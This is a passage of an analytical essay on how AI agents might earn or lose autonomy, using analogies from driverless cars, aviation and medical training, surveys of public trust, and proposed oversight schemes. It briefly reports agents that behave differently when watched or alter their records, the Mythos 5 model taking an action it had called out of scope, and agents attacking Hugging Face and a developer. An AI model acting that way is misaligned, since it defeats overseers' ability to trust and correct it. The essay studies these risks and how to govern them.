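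Tara Kennedy and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-care assessment of medical trainee competence for independent clinical work*, studied how supervisors in Canadian teaching hospitals decided how much independence to allow trainees. Besides knowledge and skill, supervisors considered whether trainees were conscientious, told the truth and recognised the limits of their ability. If they doubted any of these, they would check the trainee's findings more closely. Ten Cate and Carrie Chen later added agency, meaning a proactive attitude to the work, to a similar list.

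These qualities matter because a supervisor outside the room depends on the trainee to report what happened, as the DMV depended on Cruise. A skilled trainee who hides a mistake is more dangerous at level 3 than a less skilled one who calls for help. The study describes how supervisors made these decisions but does not show that the decisions were right. Supervisors may confuse confidence with competence.

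In another study, from 2009, Kennedy and colleagues found that trainees sometimes avoided asking for help because they feared it would make them look less capable. A training programme that rewards independence can therefore discourage trainees from asking for the help that makes their independence safe. A retailer would make the same mistake if it promoted the refund agent that referred the fewest cases to employees. It could instead plant claims that its policy does not cover and count how many the agent refers.

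Supervisors make some of these decisions on the spot, for one patient on one night. A committee makes the more lasting ones, based on observations from several people over months. This prevents one lenient supervisor from deciding alone, though the committee is not fully independent, since the hospital also needs the trainees' labour. Entrustment can also lapse, and Ten Cate and other researchers recommend an expiry date for tasks that a doctor has stopped practising.

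### What the three histories share

The permissions that worked were all narrow. A regulator or committee approved a particular car for certain roads, a particular aircraft and engine up to a set distance, or a particular trainee for a specific task. Each permission was then extended using evidence from conditions close to those of the next step.

| | Self-driving cars | Long flights on two engines | Trainee doctors |
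|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for more independence | Test miles, crash reports and a safety case | Shutdown rates and airline experience | Many observations of skill, honesty and judgement |
| Who judges | State regulators, mostly from company data | Aviation authorities, with data from makers and airlines | Supervisors and a committee |
| How permission shrinks | Limits on roads or hours, a driver back in the car, or suspension | Shorter permitted distance, or grounding | Closer supervision of that task, or of all work |

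Incident reports made each arrangement possible because they let the people deciding how much independence to grant learn from small failures. Engine shutdowns, robotaxi errors in construction zones and trainees' wrong diagnoses that supervisors correct are all far more common than deaths. An organisation with an AI agent could count comparable events, such as refunds that a reviewer corrects or attempts to use a forbidden tool, and should include those that cause no harm.

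Withdrawing independence depends on having something to fall back on. Waymo's cars can take city streets instead of freeways, an aircraft can fly a longer route and a consultant can step in for a trainee. When the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, airlines that had bought it had to cancel flights for well over a year, and a regulator that foresees such disruption has a reason to hesitate. A benefits agency that had let its caseworkers go after giving their work to an AI would be in a worse position than the airlines.

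### Where the comparison breaks down

An engine's shutdown rate is good evidence of its reliability because engines don't act strategically. They fail at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching, and they can't perform well in order to win approval for Atlantic flights. The formula for the chance of losing both engines would be worthless if the second engine could time its failure to follow the first's. An AI agent's recorded failure rate is weaker evidence, since an agent may behave differently under observation and, as METR found, may alter the record.

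The people in these histories acted strategically, or at least had reasons to. Cruise wanted to protect its reputation, Boeing wanted to avoid costly pilot training, and trainees wanted to look capable. Regulators and supervisors responded by checking honesty separately from performance, punishing concealment, and seeking evidence from people who didn't share those interests. The same measures can be applied to the companies that build AI agents. It is less clear how to apply them to the agents themselves, since a fine or the loss of a career may not matter to software.

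Medicine's safeguards have also failed against someone determined to exploit trust. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor whom many patients admired, killed about 215 of them between 1975 and 1998, according to the public inquiry. He usually worked alone and often signed the death certificates. Supervision during his training could not have protected those patients, because his training was over. Researchers later found that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised suspicion years earlier. Even at level 4, therefore, some checks should remain that the doctor or agent does not control.

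A surgeon with twenty good years behind them is still largely the same person, and an engine type may stay in service for decades, with engineers tracking each modification. An AI developer may replace a model within months, before it has served the year that an airline needed at the 120-minute limit. Agents accumulate tasks much faster than airlines accumulate flights, which makes up for some of the lost time. But more tasks don't help with failures that take time to appear, such as a refund rule that customers learn to exploit over several months, or a wrongly refused benefit that a tribunal restores a year later.

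If a hospital gives one trainee a task too early, only that trainee's patients are at risk. Copies of an AI model share the same faults, so in this respect AI agents are more like the Boeing 737 MAX than like doctors.

Hospitals have a procedure that fits new versions fairly well. When an experienced surgeon joins an American hospital, the hospital reviews their early cases before letting them work as they did elsewhere, but it doesn't make them repeat years of training. Proposals to license AI agents could borrow this procedure. A retailer that receives a new model could return the agent to level 2 for a few hundred refunds, including planted errors and rare large claims, and then restore its old limits task by task. The FAA's experience with the MAX suggests that the retailer, not the developer, should decide how much has changed.

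## What people say they would let AI do

Experts settled most of the questions about cars, aircraft and trainee doctors, but pollsters have been asking the public directly about AI. News reports often reduce the answers to a single level of "trust in AI". That phrase covers at least four questions: whether people trust AI's answers, whether they trust the companies behind it, whether they would let a system act alone, and whether they want someone outside the companies to set the rules.

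### Four questions behind one word

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates these questions better than most surveys. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 randomly chosen American adults between 19 and 23 March, and the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. Quinnipiac University (2026) published a second poll under the same title on 30 September. It had 1,202 respondents, according to a Turkish news report, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

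| Question | What Quinnipiac asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in answers (March) | How much of the time can you trust information that AI generates? | Most or almost all of the time: 21%. Some of the time or hardly ever: 76% |
| Trust in companies (September) | How much trust do you have in the leaders of AI companies? | A lot or some: 24%. Not so much or none: 74% |
| Letting a system act alone (March) | Would you take a job where an AI program was your direct supervisor and set your tasks and schedule? | Willing: 15%. Unwilling: 80% |
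| Outside rules (September) | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support: 86%. Oppose: 9% |

The wording matters even within one row. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies, while *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from Gallup's survey series with Bentley University, asked about businesses that use AI, which would include the retailer with its refund agent. Gallup found that only 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

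Most people credit AI companies with some good intentions. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71 per cent thought the companies were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances, and 78 per cent thought they were trying to give themselves more power, so many respondents must have believed both.

Support for outside rules is broad, but its size also depends on the alternative offered. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59 per cent favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 per cent favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59 per cent is well below 86 per cent.

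People who want rules for AI don't necessarily trust the government to write them. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. This weakens the hope that a regulator's approval could replace checks that the public can't make itself. That hope may be more realistic elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts average trust in governments to regulate AI at 54 per cent worldwide and 81 per cent in Singapore.

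### Why use can rise without trust

In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 51 per cent in March 2026, while the share who trusted information from AI at least most of the time went from 22 to 21 per cent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also found that more Americans were using chatbots while views of AI leaned negative, even among younger adults.

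Not every survey shows this pattern. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots had risen from 6 to 11 per cent since 2024, and that confidence in AI-generated information had also improved. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI almost every day fell from 22 per cent in February and March to 16 per cent in June and July, while the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Mostly the same people answered both times, so a change of sample is unlikely to explain the fall. The summer holidays may explain it better, since daily use fell most among people under 30.

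Where use of AI has grown but trust has not, one explanation is that people rely on it without trusting it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51 per cent of adults used AI for research but only 21 per cent trusted its information most of the time, so at least 30 per cent used it for research without trusting it that much. This can be sensible, because a person who believes a chatbot only some of the time can still use it to find a website or draft questions for a doctor, and then check what matters.

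But many people don't check AI's output. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. University of Melbourne researchers led the study's design and analysis, and the consulting firm KPMG collaborated on it. According to the press release, which The New Times reprinted, 66 per cent relied on AI's output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent were making mistakes in their work because of AI. If trust means checking less, people trust AI more than they tell pollsters, which fits the experiments on cognitive surrender.

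Another explanation, that people have little choice, probably accounts for some of the growth in use, mostly at work. Employers install AI tools, and search engines put AI summaries above the links. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025. But daily use for personal activities also rose, from 14 to 21 per cent, and hardly anyone has to ask a chatbot about topics they are just curious about.

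Stated trust may also measure something other than what people do with AI. Quinnipiac asked something close to how often AI is right, while Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people were willing to trust AI systems, for example by relying on their output or sharing information with them. In that survey, 46 per cent were willing, although 66 per cent used AI regularly, so at least a fifth of respondents used AI regularly without saying they were willing to trust it. They may have been expressing an opinion about AI in general. In all 47 countries, people trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effect on society, so a single trust score mixes a judgement about the tool with a judgement about its effect on the world.

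I find this last explanation the most convincing, because it also accounts for why daily users worry about AI almost as much as Americans overall. Rutgers found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans. Trust may still affect use. People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones (57 against 39 per cent) and more likely to use it regularly (80 against 58 per cent). Trust may encourage use there, use may build trust, or both may reflect greater optimism about technology. Researchers could learn more by asking people how much they trust a system and then recording, with their consent, how often they check it.

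### Which decisions people would hand over

Many more people say they have used AI than say they have let it act on its own. The accounting and consulting firm EY, which sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reports that 84 per cent had used AI in the past six months, but 16 per cent had used AI that acts without human intervention. Ten per cent had let an agent buy something for them. The 16 per cent figure may be too high, because EY's examples of such AI include automatically refilling a shopping cart, which shops could do long before they had AI agents.

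EY describes openness to delegation as high, citing the 36 per cent who would prefer AI to apply discounts at checkout automatically and the 34 per cent who would prefer it to resolve customer service issues without their involvement. Both jobs are easy and low-stakes, and in each case about two-thirds of people did not choose to hand the job over. A smaller share, 21 per cent, would prefer AI to schedule appointments. The release also describes two results of 66 per cent differently, calling the first "two-thirds" and the second, the share who said human oversight remains essential, "almost seven in 10".

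People are more reluctant to accept AI that has power over them or over other people's lives than AI that acts for them, which is what EY asked about. Only 15 per cent would accept an AI supervisor, as the table shows, and 51 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, with 36 per cent in favour. CBS News (2026) found in March that people who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to say the military should not use it for analysis.

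When researchers offer only a human or an algorithm, most people choose the human. In nationally representative samples from six countries, a strong majority did so across ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. But most people chose a combination when Quinnipiac offered one. Asked what they would prefer if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent wanted a combination, 14 per cent the human alone and 3 per cent the AI alone.

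Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes this as a sign of distrust in AI. Respondents may also have made a reasonable guess that two readers catch more than one does. They weren't told whether the combination was more accurate than the AI alone, and it might not be, since doctors sometimes overrule good advice. A pollster could find out what people value by adding to the question that the AI makes fewer mistakes when no doctor is involved. Anyone who still asked for a doctor would be giving up accuracy for something else, perhaps having a person who is accountable for the result.

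Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, asked 610 people in Italy, mostly students under 30, about decisions ranging from choosing a driving route to job interviews, credit checks and criminal trials. Respondents preferred mixed arrangements, such as a human judge with AI support. In the criminal case, people who wanted a mixed decision trusted automation slightly more than those who wanted a human alone. General trust in automation correlated with respondents' answers at no more than 0.26, so it is a weak predictor of which decisions someone would hand over. Milella and Cabitza collected their data between November 2022 and January 2024, before most people had heard of AI agents, and recruited largely through computer science students. Quinnipiac also found a preference for mixed decisions in a national sample, which makes this result more believable.

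People can approve of a mixed arrangement even when the human does little. In experiments on computer-assisted public decisions, people rated procedures with high human involvement the fairest and purely automated ones the least fair. They rated a machine with only slight human involvement as highly as a human with full discretion. The benefits agency could therefore gain public approval by adding a caseworker who signs off on hundreds of claims a day without reading them.

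### Whether a good safety record brings trust

Regulators extended permission to aircraft as the evidence of safety grew. Genetically modified food is a test of whether the public would do the same. An opinion article in IPS Journal reports that 37 per cent of Americans thought such food was safe in 2014 and 27 per cent in 2020. About 88 per cent of scientists in a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought it was safe. The 2014 and 2020 figures may not be comparable, because offering "don't know" as an option can lower the share of people who answer "safe". Either way, after the food had been on sale for two decades, most Americans did not say it was safe.

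People have eaten genetically modified food widely despite low confidence in it, just as they use AI heavily despite doubts about it. Most American maize and soya is genetically modified, and shoppers seldom notice. Lack of choice explains more of the heavy use of modified food than of AI.

One reason to expect AI to do better is that a person who uses a chatbot every day sees many of its successes and some of its mistakes, whereas a shopper gets no sign that modified maize has been harmless. This experience could raise trust in the chatbot's answers, which may be why AP-NORC found an improvement. It would do less for trust in the companies, because daily use reveals little about their motives.

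Public opinion of self-driving cars has improved slowly. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Most of that shift was towards thinking AI drives about as well as people, rather than better, even though Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Gallup asked about AI in general, and many respondents have never seen a Waymo. Still, a safety record can affect the opinions only of people who hear about it and believe whoever reports it.

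The IPS Journal article argues that this belief depends on trust in institutions. The share of Americans who considered vaccines extremely important fell from 64 per cent in 2001 to 40 per cent in 2024, a decline the article attributes mainly to falling trust in institutions and information sources. It also notes that countries more excited about AI, such as India and Sweden, have more trust in government than the United States does, citing a survey by the public relations firm Edelman. Comparing a handful of countries can't establish the cause, but the examples of vaccines and modified food don't support the idea that people will automatically trust a system once it has proved itself.

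### Opinion after the summer of 2026

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before July's incidents, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face and an outside developer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, put the share at 63 per cent, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71 per cent in May. After the summer, an AP-NORC poll found 64 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

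These polls offered different answer options, so comparing them can't reliably show a change of a few points. In Pew's survey 16 per cent chose "not sure", and excluding them would raise the figure to 75 per cent. Quinnipiac's repeated question is a better guide. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did.

Most of the more alarming results from September have no earlier figure for comparison. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but it had not asked about this in its March poll. It also found in September that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18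 September, also found more concern about human misuse than about autonomous agents, and closer supervision of agents would address only the latter.

CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's poll, in which 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down.

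Even a clear shift would not have shown that the incidents caused it. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The second survey ended on 19 July, probably too early for most respondents to have heard about that month's incidents. If Annenberg had asked a few weeks later, many readers would have attributed the rise to the rogue agents. By September, AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown and an approaching election could also have changed opinion. To isolate the effect of an incident, researchers could show an account of it to a random half of their respondents and compare the two groups' answers.

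### What a poll can't justify

The benefits agency can learn from these surveys whether people would accept an automated system, but not whether it has given them good enough reasons to. The surveys may also miss the people with the strongest objections. Suppose one adult in 50 claims the disability benefit. A national poll of 1,200 would reach about 24 claimants, and probably only one of them would have a variable condition, the kind the agency's system often gets wrong. If that person objected and everyone else approved, the agency could announce that more than 99 per cent of the public supported its plan.

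## Rules proposed for extending and withdrawing autonomy

Before the benefits agency lets its system decide claims alone, it needs a rule for when to extend that permission and when to withdraw it. Companies, researchers and governments have proposed several such rules. They differ mainly in what evidence they require, who judges it, what causes permission to be reduced and whether the people affected have a say.

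### Anthropic's promise to Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants them to have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a new version in January and warned that Claude's outputs might not always match it. The constitution, published as *Claude's Constitution*, lists what Anthropic will try to do for Claude, and the last item is to "give Claude more autonomy as trust increases".

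For now, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, generally above its other ethical values. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to stop Anthropic from pausing or retraining it.

Anthropic's argument for this compares four cases.

| | The model has good values | The model has flawed values |
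|---|---|---|
| It accepts oversight | Little is lost when it defers to people | People can correct it before a disaster |
| It resists oversight | Disaster may be avoided, but only by luck | The result could be catastrophic |

Some invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose overseers think there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is flawed. If it is sound, making it defer to people loses 10 units of benefit. If it is flawed and resists correction, it does 10,000 units of harm, half of which overseers could have prevented. Oversight then loses 9.9 units of expected benefit (0.99 × 10) but prevents 50 units of expected harm (0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000). If better evidence reduces the chance of a flaw to one in 10,000, oversight prevents only 0.5 units of expected harm and still loses about 10 units of benefit. The same reasoning that supports oversight today would then support more autonomy.

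The 1 per cent is the overseers' estimate, so a model with excellent values gains nothing from having them until somebody can verify them. Anthropic admits that it may be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could better verify Claude's trustworthiness, and that it may be approaching the issue in the wrong way.

The argument also assumes that a model with flawed values would still accept oversight, although the same imperfect training has to produce both its values and its acceptance of oversight. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by asking Claude to value oversight for its own sake, whether or not it agrees with the company's reasons. Whether training can achieve this is an empirical question. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so it may not fully cover Mythos 5, but that model's attack on an outside developer shows that a model can say an action is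 out of scope and take it anyway. The expected benefit of oversight also depends on how much harm overseers can prevent, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

Anthropic says a model that always submitted to control would be dangerous, because its good behaviour would depend entirely on its developer behaving well. It therefore wants Claude to stop short of full submission, but to be closer to it than would ultimately be ideal.

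The promise is a loose rule for extending autonomy because it sets no threshold. Anthropic says trust usually depends on direct checks, a track record or both, and that people still need to develop ways to tell how far to trust an AI's judgement in each type of situation. When Anthropic, its business customers and users disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes, and it can restrict a model whenever it chooses. The constitution will also change, and thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it does not specify who is in charge of changes or must approve them.

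### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading developers and government institutes. Its 2026 edition came with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of the report's ten principles is that people should make decisions at defined points, which are chosen based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The principle supports graduated autonomy, in which agents earn more freedom by proving reliable instead of receiving it by default.

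The report proposes that developers use data on an agent's performance to determine when approvals can be relaxed, while the organisations that deploy agents choose how to supervise them. It recommends withdrawing autonomy in proportion to the problem, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down. It also says that the controls should be outside the agent's reach and that monitoring should not rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

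This is more practical than a general promise, but it does not specify how much reliability is enough. The contributors acknowledge that governance has not kept up with how organisations grant and adjust autonomy. They also exclude agents that pursue bad goals while working exactly as engineered, which would include an agent that behaves well to earn trust.

A framework for company software has the same gap. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe four stages. An agent first advises people, then shares the planning and work with them, then does limited tasks under review, and finally works more independently within set policies. They say demonstrated reliability should determine when an agent moves up, but they don't say how to measure it. Their example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is close to the refund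 case, but it only illustrates the framework and doesn't test it.

Their example also shows how a human check can come to depend on AI. The company requires a person to approve each email after the agent generates it. In the sample log, a language model reads the agent's progress records and decides whether that condition has been met. If the model gets this wrong, nobody is asked to approve the email. A retailer could avoid the problem for large refunds by having ordinary software compare the amount with the limit.

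### Certificates from an outside body

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certifier could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case.

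The certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. If the developer changes any of these, it must renew the certificate, although minor updates could get a faster review. This is stricter than California's rules for self-driving cars, which let a company rewrite much of its driving software without new approval.

However, a certificate would mainly show how much an agent involves its user, not whether the agent is safe. A certified refund agent might reliably ask for approval before each large payment and still recommend the wrong amount. Feng and colleagues suggest using the certificate as part of a wider safety case. They provide for renewing it after a change but not for suspending it after an accident, so a certifier would need a way to learn of accidents and the power to act on them.

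Letting developers resubmit makes it more likely that an unsuitable agent will be certified. Suppose such an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the certifier's tests. If its developer makes small changes and submits it 20 times, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The certifier should therefore count earlier failures as evidence, and use new tests each time so that the developer can't train the agent to pass the old ones.

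### Permission that lapses with its evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that continually recalculates what an agent may do, unlike a certificate, which stays in force until someone renews or cancels it. The person or organisation in charge sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Within that ceiling, the agent has only as much authority as current evidence justifies under a written policy. This authority shrinks when evidence lapses and can recover when new evidence arrives, but the software can never raise the ceiling.

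Evidence counts only if it is valid and applicable. It is valid if it is still sound as a record, and applicable if present conditions match those in which it was collected. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If markets become chaotic, the test results are still valid, but they no longer show that the agent can trade safely. The software might then lower the agent's trading limits or require a person to approve each order, even though the agent has not changed.

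The retailer could use this scheme for its refund agent. Suppose it sets a ceiling of $500 and adopts the policy that the expected loss must not exceed $0.50 per refund, even if the agent is as unreliable as its record allows. After *n* checked refunds without a mistake, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/*n*. If a failure can cost no more than the refund itself, the highest refund the agent may pay alone, *L*, satisfies

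(3/*n*) × *L* = $0.50, so *L* = *n*/6 dollars

With 3,000 clean refunds, the agent may pay up to the full $500.

If the developer replaces the model behind the agent, the record of 3,000 refunds no longer applies because it describes the old model. The limit falls to zero, and an employee must approve every refund. After 300 clean checks on the new model, the agent may pay refunds of up to $50 without approval, and after 600, up to $100. The checks must include claims near the next limit.

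Suppose the software authorised a $300 refund two minutes before the model was updated, and the refund is still in the payment queue. Shajari's scheme numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches that number to every authorisation. If the refund was authorised under version 41 and the current version is 42, the payment system rejects it, and the refund must be authorised again under the new limit.

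Restoring the full limit through live checks would take 100 hours of an employee's time, at two minutes per check. If the developer replaced the model every month, rechecking would take up more than half of one person's working time. The retailer could restore the limit sooner by giving the new model the 3,000 old claims, whose correct answers it already knows, and reading only the cases where the model's answer differs. This would expose many ordinary mistakes within hours, but it would not show how the model handles new kinds of claim or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The retailer should therefore still check some live refunds before restoring the $500 limit.

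The scheme works only if the retailer learns about the change. A developer might update a model without telling the retailer, and the retailer's customers might discover a new way to cheat before anyone records it. Shajari accepts that the software can respond only to changes it observes. He tested the design with one prototype, a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored the agent's authority as intended and rejected outdated orders. The tests show that the mechanism can work, but not that it prevents harm in practice or that organisations will write sensible policies for it.

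### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so the Act would cover the agency's system but probably not the refund agent. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

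The duty was originally meant to apply from 2 August 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The agency could therefore introduce its system more than a year before the duty takes effect.

The Act requires oversight to suit a system's risk, autonomy and context, but it has no procedure for reducing oversight as the system's record improves. It also doesn't require an agency to show that its overseers catch a given share of errors, even though people often miss them. An agency could meet the formal duty with trained staff who can stop the system but have more claims than they can read.

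American law has a more precise procedure for changes to medical software. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. It can then release an update without a new application if the update follows the plan and passes the tests in it.

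For example, the maker of a tool that detects tumours could plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify which images to use for testing and how accurate the tool must be. If the retrained tool isn't accurate enough, the maker can't release it under the plan. Similarly, the EU's AI Act generally requires a new assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified, but not when a learning system changes in ways its developer specified at the first assessment.

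Setting the test before anyone knows the result makes it harder to lower the standard for a disappointing update. The retailer could copy this by agreeing with its developer on the claims that every new model must handle correctly. The method works less well for replacing a general-purpose model with a much more capable one, because nobody can describe in advance everything the new model will do differently.

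In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but the legislation would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

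The waiting period would restrict a company's internal use of its own new model, which customers and regulators see least. It would also give testers more time than the six days outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had. But waiting produces evidence only if someone tests the model during that time, and someone must be able to extend the wait for a bad result to matter. Some failures may also take longer than 90 days to appear.

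### Developers who grade their own systems

A developer earns more when customers let its agents do more, so it has an interest in concluding that the agents deserve autonomy. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that its commercial incentives might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. Even an honest team that has spent months on a model may explain away a worrying result, or stop testing once it gets a good one.

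Developers know their systems best, and some publish results that reflect badly on them, as Anthropic did when it reported how many overreaching actions its automated reviewer had missed. But outsiders can't easily discover what a developer has left out. Some laws have the same weakness. The EU lets developers assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, and under an FDA plan the manufacturer tests each update.

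Outside testing helps if the testers choose some of the tests, see the failures as well as the successes, and don't depend on the developer for future work. A company that sold autonomy certificates to developers would have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency, because the companies it assessed would be paying it. A retailer is in a better position to test its own refund agent than the developer or the certificate seller, because it loses money when the agent overpays, but it has less reason to look for customers who were wrongly refused.

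| Scheme | Evidence required | Who decides | What reduces autonomy | What affected people can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Checks, a track record or both, with no threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic's decision, at any time | Comment if Anthropic asks |
| Singapore Consensus | Performance in use | Developers and deployers | Anomalies, with a response in proportion | Receive explanations they can follow |
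| Certificates from Feng and colleagues | An autonomy case and private tests | An outside certifier | A changed model, tool or setting | No defined role |
| Shajari's continuous authorisation | Evidence that is still valid and applicable | The organisation in charge, through its policy | Lapsed evidence or changed conditions | Only what the policy allows |
| EU AI Act | An assessment, often by the developer | The developer, with regulators able to intervene | Signs of risk | Complain, and ask for an explanation of some decisions |
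| FDA change plans | Tests agreed in advance | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer applies it | Failed tests, or a change outside the plan | No direct role in each update |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments and outside tests | Government, for risky training | A government block | Act through elected representatives |

The last column is the weakest. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Shany notes that Anthropic addresses the constitution primarily to Claude, and argues that it underplays the effects on individuals and humanity. Anthropic consulted people outside the company, including law professors and a Catholic bishop, but it chose whom to ask and what to do with their answers. The EU's rights to complain and to receive an explanation are stronger because a company can't ignore them. But they help people challenge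 decisions a system has already made, and don't give them a vote on whether it should decide alone.

Affected people could have a larger role without being able to veto every update. The benefits agency could ask organisations for people with multiple sclerosis to write some of the test claims, since they know how the condition varies and have nothing to gain from the system passing. It could also reduce the system's authority when appeals succeed. For example, if a review found that more than 5 per cent of a random sample of refusals for one type of condition were wrong, caseworkers would automatically resume handling those claims. Sampling matters because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

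### The case against full autonomy

All these schemes allow agents to become more independent. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* that developers should stop short of full autonomy. They describe a scale on which a model controls more of what a program does at each level. At the top, the model can write and run new code beyond limits that people have set. They argue that the risks to people grow as people give up control, because an agent can act on its errors before anyone checks them, and an agent with wide access can expose private data or be hijacked.

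Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should build partly autonomous agents over which people keep meaningful control. One of their examples is from 1980, when American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems.

The example is good evidence for having an independent check where an error could be catastrophic. It is weaker evidence that a person must always provide that check, since the other warning systems supplied the information that exposed the mistake. Feng and colleagues also describe two situations that might justify an agent with no user involvement. The work may be so complex that people who intervene make it worse, or the agent may run in an environment where its actions can't affect the outside world.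 They still think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

The disagreement with gradual extension is partly about how much autonomy an agent ends up with. A refund agent that pays up to $500 without approval is not fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, because the retailer still limits what it can do. Their objection applies more directly to a company that treats each successful stage as a reason to remove another limit, and to an agent whose formal limits don't constrain it in practice because its overseers can no longer follow its work.

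A supporter of gradual extension could reply that a permanent limit will sometimes block a system that is safer than the people it would replace, and that money or lives will be lost as a result. The loss is small for refunds but could be large in medicine. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how bad the worst failure would be and whether anyone could reverse it, and a good average record is not enough to determine either. The retailer can raise the agent's limit as its record improves while still preventing the agent from changing the software that blocks payments above that limit.
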